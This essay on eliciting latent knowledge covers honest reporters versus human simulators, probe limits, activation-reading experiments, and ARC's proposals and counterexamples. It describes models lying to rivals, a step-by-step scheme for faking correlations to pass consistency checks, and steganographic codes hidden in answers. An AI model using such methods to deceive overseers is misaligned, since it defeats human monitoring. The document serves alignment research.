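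The comparison used 1,500 questions about short texts. The reader received a single activation without the text. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.286 when reading its own activations, and the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 0.274 when reading the same ones. The difference of 0.012 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.022, and Llama did better on 53.5% of the questions. For activations from Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 0.004 with an interval that included zero, and Gemma did better on 49.4% of the questions.

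A larger outside reader, Qwen3 14B, did better still, scoring 0.296 on Llama's activations. That is slightly above Llama's score on its own activations, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives no confidence interval for the comparison. Self-reading kept its most consistent advantage on questions about particular facts, where a slight mismatch between the two models' representations can lose a name or a date. Results on classification and summaries were mixed.

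These results look less favourable to weight sharing than those of Li, Guo and colleagues, who found large gaps between a copy and other models. The tasks differ, since one set of questions is about the text and the other is about features and interventions. The adapters' heavy training probably matters too. It does for Qwen what the mapping trained in advance did for the 70B Llama. On this evidence, a reader that shares weights learns earlier and from less data, but an outside reader can mostly catch up with more data.

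A model that read its own activations was not reliable either. Two judge models checked samples of 50 answers that Qwen3 4B had given about its own activations. On factual questions, the judges found the topic at least partly right in 64% and 70% of the answers, and the details at least partly right in only 30% and 24%. One published failure concerns a report that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon. The answer was fluent and close to the subject, but it got the actor and the event wrong, describing Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp.

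### Is the second model gone?

Making the reporter an output head on the predictor comes closest to removing the second model. If the head is a simple lookup, it has no conclusions of its own to suppress. But it may still look up the variable for what the owner believes, which would make it an ordinary human simulator. Sharing weights doesn't solve that original problem, and it makes the variable easier to find.

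A larger head can reason about what it reads, and a copy of the predictor certainly can. The copy could fail like the simulator in the fake-screen example, which detects the theft and still gives the answer the owner would give. Even if every fact the copy used came from weights it shares with the predictor, it would reach its conclusion about this theft in its own run, separate from the predictor's.

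When people ask a single model about itself, the same network does the task and writes the reply. The reply can still disagree with at least two things: what the network worked out while doing the task and what it works out while replying. If there were a method for reading the network's conclusions, sharing weights would simplify the two honesty problems, because people could use the same method at both stages.

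Sharing weights does not supply the method, however, and neither would a chain of copies. Each copy is as large as the last, so none is small enough for people to check directly. If the predictor has a blind spot about transistors, a copy has the same one, so their agreement gives the owner little reassurance.

The scores above all measure access, on questions for which researchers had a text, a label or the result of an intervention, and training rewarded answers that matched it. They make it more believable that a copy could tell the owner about the theft. An honesty guarantee would also require a reason to expect the copy to do so when the labels in that situation would have rewarded the opposite answer. Li, Guo and colleagues do not claim to offer such a guarantee. They say that people should always check self-descriptions by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn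 that accurate self-descriptions may lead users to trust a model too much, and that systems with a better understanding of how they work might be better at deceiving people.

Imitation can take few parameters whether or not the reporter borrows the predictor's model of people, so Christiano and colleagues expect that preventing it will require something other than a preference for simple reporters.

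## Does it help to limit how much the reporter can compute?

Limiting the reporter can make it too simple to reach one conclusion and state another, but it can't ensure that the reporter reads the right part of the predictor. People can limit the number of parameters the reporter has, the computation it does for each answer, or the information it receives from the predictor.

All three use evidence that the answers don't provide. Friedl and colleagues showed that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty. Two reporters that give the same answers in training may still differ in size or speed, so a limit might separate them.

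### Adding a penalty to the loss

Christiano and colleagues impose each limit as a penalty. Write θ for the reporter's parameters, *q* for the question and *z* for the predictor's latent state. Training then minimises

answer loss + λ × penalty(*q*, *z*, θ),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and is 0.1 in their sample code. To limit parameters, the penalty is the sum of the squared parameters. To limit time, it is the time the reporter takes to answer. In practice, engineers would calculate this time from the network's design, because training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the parameters.

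The direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss when every label is correct, so only the penalty separates them. Any positive weight λ on the penalty favours whichever reporter has the smaller penalty, so the method works only if that reporter is the translator.

### Fewer parameters

A translator may need fewer parameters than a human simulator because it only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate to one another.

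The advantage could be larger for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of its model of people to answer well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter could be useful, because people could train a general reporter to agree with it.

Christiano and colleagues reject a limit on the reporter's computation as a guarantee of honesty because the translator can become more complicated than the simulator, even for a single kind of question. A larger predictor may need a more complicated translator, as in the example of low-level physics, but the simulator relies on people's own model of the world, which does not grow with the predictor.

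Their Game of Life example makes this more precise. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only cell counts. Suppose someone asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the object's pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of all grid histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The simulator takes the cell counts from each history, works out what objects a person would infer from them, and reports the probability the person would give.

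Now suppose the objects are larger patterns. A pattern of *n* cells takes about *n* bits to store, one per cell, unless regularities allow a shorter description. But the simulator stores only how people expect the object to behave, and "moves in a straight line at speed 2" is just as short for a large object as for a small one. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the simulator's complexity to grow more slowly than the number of cells.

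For illustration, suppose the translator costs *n* bits and the simulator costs 5,000 + 10√*n* bits.

| Cells in the object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,316 | Translator |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,707 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | Simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | Simulator |

The amounts of computation are equal at about 5,760 cells. Different constants would move this point but not remove it, because an amount proportional to *n* eventually exceeds one that grows with √*n*.

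Replacing the penalty with a fixed cap doesn't solve the problem. At 1,000 cells, any cap between 1,000 and 5,316 bits admits the translator and excludes the simulator. At 10,000 cells, no cap does this, because the simulator needs a cap of only 6,000 bits and the translator needs 10,000.

These figures also assume that the simulator needs its own model of people. A simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people may be tiny, so a limit on parameters could favour it from the start.

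### Less time

A time limit seems promising because a translator can look up an answer, whereas a simulator has to reason through the human's model of the scene to answer even one question.

The Game of Life example shows how this advantage could disappear. The translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, so its work grows in proportion to *n*. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, a translator might have to read a vast number of them to answer almost any question, which could take a lot of computation even if it did very little with each one.

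But this comparison leaves out the number of object histories that a person could imagine. In the sample code, the simulator checks all of them for each history of cells that the predictor considers possible. The number of imagined histories doesn't depend on *n*, so it doesn't affect how fast the amount of computation grows with *n*, but it could still be enormous.

A simulator that makes the best inferences it can using human concepts will find some inferences extremely hard, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This reuse may save more computation as predictors become larger and solve harder problems.

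This is the strongest argument for a time limit, but it doesn't apply to a limit on parameters. A short program can run for a long time, so harder problems don't necessarily require a larger simulator.

As a rough illustration, suppose a scene contains *k* hidden yes-or-no facts and the simulator has to try all 2ᵏ combinations, while the translator always takes 10¹² steps. At *k* = 30, the simulator takes about 10⁹ steps, far fewer than the translator. At *k* = 40, they take about the same number. At *k* = 50, the simulator takes about 10¹⁵ steps, so a limit of 10¹³ steps would allow the translator to answer but not the simulator.

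Training would favour the translator for this reason only if the training set contained cases that the predictor had solved but the simulator could not. The predictor and the simulator would probably both fail on encrypted messages.

Christiano and colleagues add that the simulator might find another shortcut that saves more time than translation. They have no training set that rules this out, but they can't show that no such set exists. They consider this counterexample much less discouraging than the one for parameters and leave the idea open for further research.

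A penalty on computation time might also be useful if it only partly worked. The fastest reporter could combine a translator with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning the translator and the shortcuts in a form that lets people use them separately. People would use both to do well under the penalty, then drop the shortcuts when they wanted a reliable answer. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force bad reporters to rely on translation in this way.

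### Less information

People could also restrict which of the predictor's values the reporter uses. A human simulator needs the predicted footage to work out what a person will see, while a translator needs the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor may compute before the footage.

A reporter that can't see the footage could still reconstruct it from those earlier variables. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalise the total computation behind an answer, including both the reporter's own work and the work the predictor did to compute the values that the reporter reads. A reporter that needs the footage is then penalised for the computation that produces it, whether it reconstructs the footage or reads it from the predictor.

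The example of the thief with a fake screen shows why limiting the reporter's computation might help. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip on camera, because that determines what the owner will believe.

The counterexample reverses the order. Suppose a highly skilled robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it's clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but still unclear whether the robber will steal it.

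A reporter penalised for computation time saves time by stopping as soon as it can justify an answer. We want it to say "yes" only when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room. It could finish sooner by also saying "yes" whenever it finds an argument that the owner will believe the diamond is there. That reporter answers "yes" immediately after the tampering, before the predictor has computed whether a theft follows. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty can favour the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

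### Why no limit matches the line between reading and reasoning

An example with two bits shows that limits on a reporter's size, time or input cannot even distinguish a reporter that reads a conclusion from one that draws it.

Suppose the vault has an alarm with a switch at each of two doors. The alarm is on when exactly one switch is up. This rule is called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

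The first predictor stores the switch positions as *x* and *y*. It uses *x* to forecast the picture from a camera at one door and *y* to forecast the picture at the other, but never combines them. A reporter that says whether the alarm is on therefore has to reach that conclusion itself by computing *x* ⊕ *y*.

The second predictor does work out whether the alarm is on, and it uses this belief, *c*, to forecast a siren. But it stores the belief in masked form, as a second bit, *k*, and the value *m* = *c* ⊕ *k*. A later layer recovers *c* by computing *m* ⊕ *k*. A reporter that does the same is reading a belief that the predictor has already formed.

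| First stored bit | Second stored bit | Reporter's output in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same reporter works for both predictors, with the same parameters, number of steps and two bits of input. Any limit on these quantities therefore either allows the reporter in both cases or rules it out in both. Aaronson's suggestion that an interpreter be weaker than the problem it interprets doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

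A linear reader, for example, is too weak for both. It multiplies the two bits by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To produce the table, it would need

0 ≤ *t*, *w*₁ > *t*, *w*₂ > *t* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. A linear reader therefore can't infer the alarm's state from the switches, but it also can't recover the second predictor's belief. A reader with a small hidden layer can do both.

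The two predictors differ in how they use the bits. If researchers changed *m* inside the second predictor, its forecast of the siren would change. The first predictor makes no forecast that depends on the combination of *x* and *y*.

Real networks may not often mask their beliefs like this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested networks trained on parity, which for two bits is exclusive-or. Linear probes recovered the answer with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%. So a network that needs an exclusive-or may store the result where a linear reader can find it. But these networks learned parity as their main task, and a guarantee would also have to cover predictors that store such results differently.

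### An older dispute about probes

Researchers were arguing about how powerful a probe should be before the term ELK was introduced. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech has read them from a language model or learned to identify them on its own.

As a control, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model couldn't have learned these assignments, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

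On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. Much of the larger probe's capacity was evidently unnecessary for the real task, but it made memorisation easier.

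Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the model's activations reduces uncertainty about the property being probed for. A probe that performs worse gives a looser lower bound on that quantity. On this view, there is no real distinction between the activations encoding the property and the probe learning the task.

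Pimentel and colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the original sentence. This result suggests that mutual information is the wrong measure for ELK. If a predictor forecasts from the opening footage and the planned actions, its activations can't contain more information about a theft than those inputs do. The owner wants to use the processing the predictor has already done on the inputs, but a reader with unlimited compute could ignore that processing and start again. They call for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

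Two other papers from 2020 combined elements of both approaches. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measured how compactly a probe can describe the labels, which reflects both accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* found that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls.

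Selectivity is still a disputed measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still recommends control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model.

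Selectivity also tests the wrong ability for a reporter. The control measures how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, but the alarm example requires the probe to combine two bits. A small probe could do that well even if it memorises poorly.

### A narrow channel to a capable reader

Another approach is to give a capable reader very little information. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a narrow channel between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a language model that answers questions about Llama.

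An encoder first compares the activations for each token with a learned dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 strongest and discards the rest. If **a** is the activation, the encoder passes on

**a**′ = W₂ · Top16(W₁**a** + **b**),

where W₁, W₂ and **b** are learned, and Top16 sets every entry except the 16 largest to zero. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trained correction, receives **a**′ and the question.

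The encoder processes the original activations without access to the question, and the decoder cannot access those activations. The choice of 16 concepts can convey about 196 bits per token, and the strength of each concept conveys further information. The original activation contains 4,096 numbers.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, with the decoder using the concepts from one stretch of text to predict the next. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users. They compared it with LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the activations without a bottleneck. After 36 million tokens of first-stage training, the two were about equally accurate on user attributes left out of the second stage.

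The bottleneck had mixed effects on harder tests. Some used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. The decoder read Llama's activations on the prompt, and a judge checked whether the decoder's answer showed awareness of the harmful action.

| Test | Result with 16 concepts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak disguised as a dream | Aware in 50% of cases | All other methods stayed below 30% |
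| Jailbreak hidden in a three-person word game | Much less aware | Removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score |
| Question with a secret hint | Some success, only after 72 million training tokens | The same decoder without the bottleneck did best, followed by LatentQA |

A narrow channel can lose information, as the word game and the secret hint show. In both, the activations contained information that the decoder could use, but it didn't get through the 16 concepts.

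Training with the bottleneck still helped on jailbreaks. The decoder did much better than LatentQA even after the bottleneck was removed, which left the two with the same architecture. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck had trained the decoder to attend to more detailed concepts. A limit may therefore be worth using in training even if people later relax it.

People can also inspect the short list of concepts. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts. This supports the decoder's answers, though the description was vague and the concept might also be active on harmless requests.

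The evidence is stronger for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output included times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of them. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence from inside Llama that dates affect its answer.

Neither the bottleneck nor the inspection stops the decoder from reasoning. In one example, Llama receives a hint that the user is male, and the descriptions of the concepts shown as relevant mention the names "Jeff" and "Luis". If those descriptions are accurate, the decoder has to infer the user's gender from the names. Claude Sonnet similarly recovered atomic numbers from a list of element names. A list containing "guard's key" and "open vault" would let the decoder name the guard in the same way.

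The decoder is still a full language model, so it could also reach one conclusion and give a different answer. The bottleneck limits the information the decoder gets about the input, but not how it reasons about that information. An owner who inspected the concepts might notice that an answer went beyond them, but would not see what the decoder had concluded.

### A simple reader can still give the wrong answer

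Limiting the reader to a linear probe avoids that risk, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that even this simple reader can fail outside the situations used to train it. In the paper, a language model plays a game in which its instructions state a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

Jayabahu trained linear probes on the model's activations to recover the bit. The answer the game requires is the true bit when the user is an ally and the opposite bit when the user is a rival. A probe trained only on ally cases therefore can't learn from the labels whether to report the true bit or the required answer.

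Each probe's result is an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case where the bit is 1 higher than a randomly chosen case where it is 0. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

In three training runs, Gemma 2 9B learned to lie to rivals every time. Probes trained only on its activations with allies scored an average of 0.006 with rivals, so anyone who trusted their output would have been wrong almost every time. Probes trained on both groups scored 1.000, so a linear probe could still read the true bit from the activations.

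In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu took two probes trained with allies under different instructions and tested both under the same instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on new cases with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same cases with rivals. Neither the probes' simplicity nor their success with allies showed which one to trust.

The probe can fail this way without doing any reasoning. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the required answer and the user's role, so a linear probe can't calculate it from those two alone. The successful probes must have used something else in the activations.

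This may have been only a copy of the bit stated in the instructions. Jayabahu tried another version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma test, probes trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But the models lied less consistently in this version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

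The probes trained on both groups also had more examples, roughly 700 compared with 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The results still show that a probe that scores perfectly on the training situations can be wrong in almost every case elsewhere.

The cases with allies resemble the SmartVault episodes that people can label, and the cases with rivals resemble the theft they can't detect. Jayabahu's remedy was to add correct labels for the cases with rivals, but the SmartVault's owner has no such labels for undetected theft. Jayabahu acknowledges that anyone monitoring a model whose deception they haven't yet caught has the same problem.

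### Choosing how tight to make the limit

A linear probe that gives the final answer directly cannot reason strategically, because that answer is the only conclusion it reaches. It needs no second reporter to check whether it is hiding a conclusion, so the regress of ever smaller reporters can stop there.

The probe can still read the wrong variable, including one the predictor uses to represent the owner's beliefs. In that case the predictor does the reasoning, so limiting the reporter's computation has no effect on it. People would still need evidence that the probe is faithful, but they wouldn't also have to show that it is honest.

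A reporter with limited compute may fail to read some of the predictor's knowledge. The owner may not notice, because a probe produces a number whether or not it has found the relevant belief. If the predictor stores its belief about the diamond in a masked form, the owner may get a confident answer based on something else.

A looser limit might recover that belief, but it would also let the reporter draw conclusions from facts the predictor never combined. The owner couldn't tell from an improved score which of these had happened. The choice of limit therefore depends on whether it would do more harm to miss some of the predictor's knowledge or to let the reporter add its own conclusions.

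## Can the answers be checked without trusting the reporter?

People can test a reporter's answers without knowing how it reached them, but every test proposed so far requires them to trust something else, such as their own sense of what is plausible or the assumption that cheating takes more work than honesty.

### Comparing answers to different inputs

A human simulator handles each input separately and gives the answer that would convince a person, so its answers to different inputs may be inconsistent. Someone who compares many of them may notice a pattern that no single answer reveals. Suppose two plans have nearly identical actions and footage, and both involve tampering, but people can detect it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one may be a simulator.

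Christiano and colleagues work through a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. For some plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans have an innocuous-looking property X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera's picture. The predictor models this mechanism and puts the chance of tampering given X at 49%. People can notice X but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%. Given X, the predictor predicts a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while people predict 2%.

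The human simulator uses the predicted footage, so it also predicts that the diamond will look safe 50% of the time. It then explains the footage as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely, so it assigns 25% to each. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

| Reporter, given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
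|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator's 0.5% seems to be a small error. It is the share of cases with both among those where the diamond looks safe, while the other figures are shares of all plans with X. Calculated the same way as the others, it would be about 0.25%, which makes the pattern slightly stronger.

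A little algebra shows where the pattern comes from. Suppose a person treats tampering and a successful defence as independent, with probabilities *t* and *d*, and either one makes the diamond look safe. Let *r* be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe divided by the person's, which here is 50% / 2% = 25. The simulator scales up the person's probabilities by *r*, so it reports

- tampering with probability *rt*
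- a safe diamond with probability *rd*
- both with probability *rtd*.

If the two were independent, the last figure would be *r*²*td*, so the simulator reports both 1/*r* times as often as independence would imply. When people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, *r* is above 1 and the simulator's answers are negatively correlated. When people overestimate it, the correlation is positive. When they estimate it correctly, *r* is 1 and this check finds no correlation.

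During training, developers could estimate whether *r* is above or below 1 by running the reporter on a random sample of inputs, and then penalise the correlation a simulator would produce. An honest reporter could also give a negative correlation, because the real events need not be independent. For example, the vault may only have the resources to do one of the two things. Christiano and colleagues argue that a simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever *r* is above 1.

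This check doesn't require trusting the reporter, but people have to judge which correlations could really exist. Some of their beliefs are mistaken, so a correct answer may conflict with them. Christiano and colleagues have no general way to write checks that tolerate human error without becoming too weak to catch anything.

One prize-winning proposal in ARC's contest was to look for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time raising a screen in front of the camera. Raising it takes 1 second the first time, 0.5 seconds the next, then 0.25 and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so no one watching can see it happen. A direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising large changes in the answer after small changes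 in the latent state might therefore favour the translator.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose latent state describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the latent state but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly. A human simulator could easily be smoother than the honest reporter.

### Faking the expected correlations

A capable reporter could pass the correlation check by working out which correlations people would find suspicious. Christiano and colleagues sketch the procedure:

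1. Start with the human simulator's probabilities.
2. Find properties X, Y and Z such that X holds for the current input and a simulator would produce a telltale correlation between Y and Z.
3. Shift the probabilities of Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, while leaving the predictions about the footage unchanged.
4. Repeat this until the penalty is low enough.

Most of this work depends on people's model of the world, so it doesn't grow with the predictor's size. The exception is finding out whether people overestimate or underestimate the effect of X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs with X, but for a large predictor this could take more computation than honest translation.

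The reporter can avoid this by using a model of intermediate size. Suppose people's model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If the intermediate model's prediction about X differs from people's, people are probably wrong, and the reporter can detect this without running the predictor. If computation is proportional to size, 1,000 runs of the intermediate model take one 500-millionth as much computation as a single run of the predictor. The intermediate model might capture only that repeated memory reads often come before a safe-looking diamond, but that would be enough to choose the direction of the fake correlation.

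The cheating reporter could even look more consistent than an honest one, because it can add correlations opposite to those expected of a simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this rules out the whole approach. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they consider this argument far from conclusive, and they think some check may make honesty much easier than cheating.

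Their reason for hope comes from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it cannot convince the verifier of any claim that would take more memory to check.

Lying is harder for two provers who cannot communicate, because each has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the verifier has asked the other. They generally can't invent a false story that stays consistent under every combination of questions, even in exponential time, so answering honestly is their best strategy for a much broader class of problems.

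A reporter's runs on different inputs resemble these provers. Each run has no information about which other inputs people will compare it with, and there are exponentially many possible comparisons. The analogy makes it plausible that consistency checks could be hard to cheat. However, the verifier in the theory asks questions designed to expose contradictions, and nobody has an equivalent set of questions for the SmartVault. If the questions are weaker, each run can use the same intermediate model to keep its answers consistent with the others.

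### Rewarding answers that another system can use

Another approach is to reward answers that carry information about the predictor's latent state. Rewarding variety alone doesn't work, because a reporter that used the latent state as a random seed for its answers would also earn the reward. Many proposals to ARC therefore rewarded answers that help a second AI system with a task.

One prize-winning design makes the system's predictions depend on the reporter's answers. The first part of the system receives the observations so far and answers questions about the scene. The second part has to predict the rest of the footage and can learn about the scene only by asking questions. A human simulator's answers leave out whatever people would miss, so the predictions should be worse whenever good ones require more than human understanding. An honest reporter passes on more of what the first part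 has worked out.

The second part could defeat the design by asking what the input was and then doing all the forecasting itself. The two parts could also develop a private code. Penalties on long or varied answers, and on questions that don't resemble human ones, would make both harder. But forcing everything through short answers might make the system predict less accurately.

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, and ARC thinks simple forms of it are almost always available. A reporter can hide a message in its choice between wordings that mean the same thing, or in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 1,000 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" with an independent probability of 90%. Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 470 bits in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses the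 answers as a code can send 1,000 bits.

The better proposals removed variation in wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter puts the code in its answers about facts that can't be determined from the footage. To take an extreme example, it could say anything about what is happening on the dark side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. People could avoid irrelevant questions like that one. But when tampering is possible, the footage also can't show whether any occurred, so the reporter may answer that question in whatever way suits the code.

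In a related proposal, the predictor gets help from an AI that reasons with human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, the helper draws conclusions, and the reporter translates them back. Human simulation seems pointless here because the predictor would already have done all the human reasoning itself. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter describes an imaginary scene containing a computer whose output determines what happens next. To understand the scene, the helper has to work out what the computer would produce. The computer is running a calculation that the predictor needs, so the helper does useful work even though the scene has almost nothing to do with the vault.

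Both designs require people to trust that no message would be more useful to the other system than the truth. It isn't clear why this should hold, and these counterexamples suggest that it often won't.

A third proposal tests the answers by intervening on the predictor. People ask what would follow if the diamond had been stolen, and training finds the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter answer that it was stolen. The predictor then reruns the rest of its computation from the changed state, and people judge whether the new answers make sense.

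A bad reporter could use one fixed part of the latent state as a signal. It simulates a human observer unless the signal has been altered, in which case it decodes the alteration as a description of an imagined event and gives the answers a person would expect to follow from that event. Altering the signal may take a much smaller change to the latent state than representing a realistic theft. If so, training selects the smaller change and the reporter passes the test. People can't confirm that the intervention changed the predictor's belief about the diamond by asking the reporter, so they would have to trust that it did.

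### Growing the reporter with the predictor

People could try to preserve honesty from an earlier reporter instead of testing a finished one. ARC gave prizes for proposals to train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter. For the simplest predictor, translating its internal state into answers may be easier than simulating a person, so the first reporter has a good chance of being honest. Training then penalises how much each reporter differs from the one before, instead of each reporter's full size.

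Switching from translation to simulation adds at least a fixed amount of complexity. If consecutive predictors are similar enough, updating the translator should add less. ARC compares this with a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates.

The difficulty is that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track cells and another moving objects, with no obvious stage in between. A predictor could add the second method gradually, giving it 1% of the weight in its forecasts, then 2%, and so on. But the translator needs a complete new dictionary as soon as it has to read the second method.

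Suppose this dictionary takes 10,000 bits and a human simulator takes 2,000. Training saves 8,000 bits by keeping the old translator for the first method and adding a simulator for the second. The resulting reporter answers honestly or imitates a person depending on how the predictor happens to store the relevant fact.

The predictor might contain its own translation between the two methods, which the reporter could reuse. ARC replies that in the cases it worries about, translation is more complicated than either method of prediction. Adding the same amount of complexity to the new method may then improve the predictor's forecasts more than a translation would.

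This chain runs in the opposite direction from the shrinking reporters discussed earlier, starting from a reporter people have good reason to trust and building towards the one they need. But they still have to trust every step, and a reporter that has partly switched to simulation may continue to match every label.

### Reporters that people never see

The problem is harder when the predictor trains new models as it works, because the outer reporter then has to train an inner reporter for each input. Christiano and colleagues offer three preliminary ideas for making the outer reporter do this honestly.

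One option is to train a system to find the inner model and show it to people, who would apply an ELK method to it directly and use the results to answer questions they couldn't otherwise label. The outer reporter would then learn from these answers. This uses imitative generalization, in which training searches for information that helps people answer well instead of training a model to answer directly. The hope is that finding the inner model is easier than both finding it and training a bad reporter for it. People would still have to trust that the system had shown them the right model in a form they could use.

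Another approach is to ask for a certificate, which is evidence that an answer is good. Suppose researchers had shown that the fastest function that answers a broad range of training questions well is always honest. Being the fastest such function would then certify a reporter's answers. The outer reporter could search for the fastest inner reporter in the same way and supply evidence that it had found it. People would then have to trust the theory connecting speed with honesty instead of the outer reporter's word, but the time limits tried so far all have possible counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues call this approach plausible but acknowledge huge uncertainties.

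The last idea is to do nothing and hope that a good method for the outer reporter also works for the inner one. A penalty that makes the outer reporter read early parts of the predictor might also make the inner reporter read early parts of the inner model. Christiano and colleagues doubt this would happen with the penalties they know of, because finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it. The penalty on the final answer would therefore have little effect on how the outer reporter searches for the inner one. They would take it as a good sign if a method did work for both, but they expect to find a method that works in the basic case first and then check whether it also works for the inner reporter.

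### Several reporters at once

If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. The reporters would differ in their penalties, architectures and training data. Some would learn from especially careful labels, and some from data the predictor had never seen, which would make its predictions of what human judges could detect less certain.

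They would listen to a minority of reporters because they expect most bad reporters to fail in the same way. A reporter that does well in training and badly elsewhere is probably imitating people, so it will report that everything is fine whenever a person would. A report of tampering that no person would have made is therefore more likely to come from a translator.

To see how much the voting rule can matter, suppose each of ten reporters has an independent 20% chance of being a translator, and that translators always report tampering while the others always miss it.

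| Rule for rejecting a plan | Chance of catching the tampering |
|---|---|
| One reporter alone reports tampering | 20% |
| At least one of ten reports tampering | 89% |
| At least six of ten report tampering | 0.6% |

The sensitive rule also produces more false alarms. If each of the ten reporters wrongly reports tampering in 1% of safe plans, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so in about 10% of safe plans.

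ARC points out that training reporters to agree with one another helps only if the group already contains translators. If training favours simulators, they will agree with each other and reinforce the wrong answer. The 89% figure would also be too high if the same bias had shaped all ten reporters.

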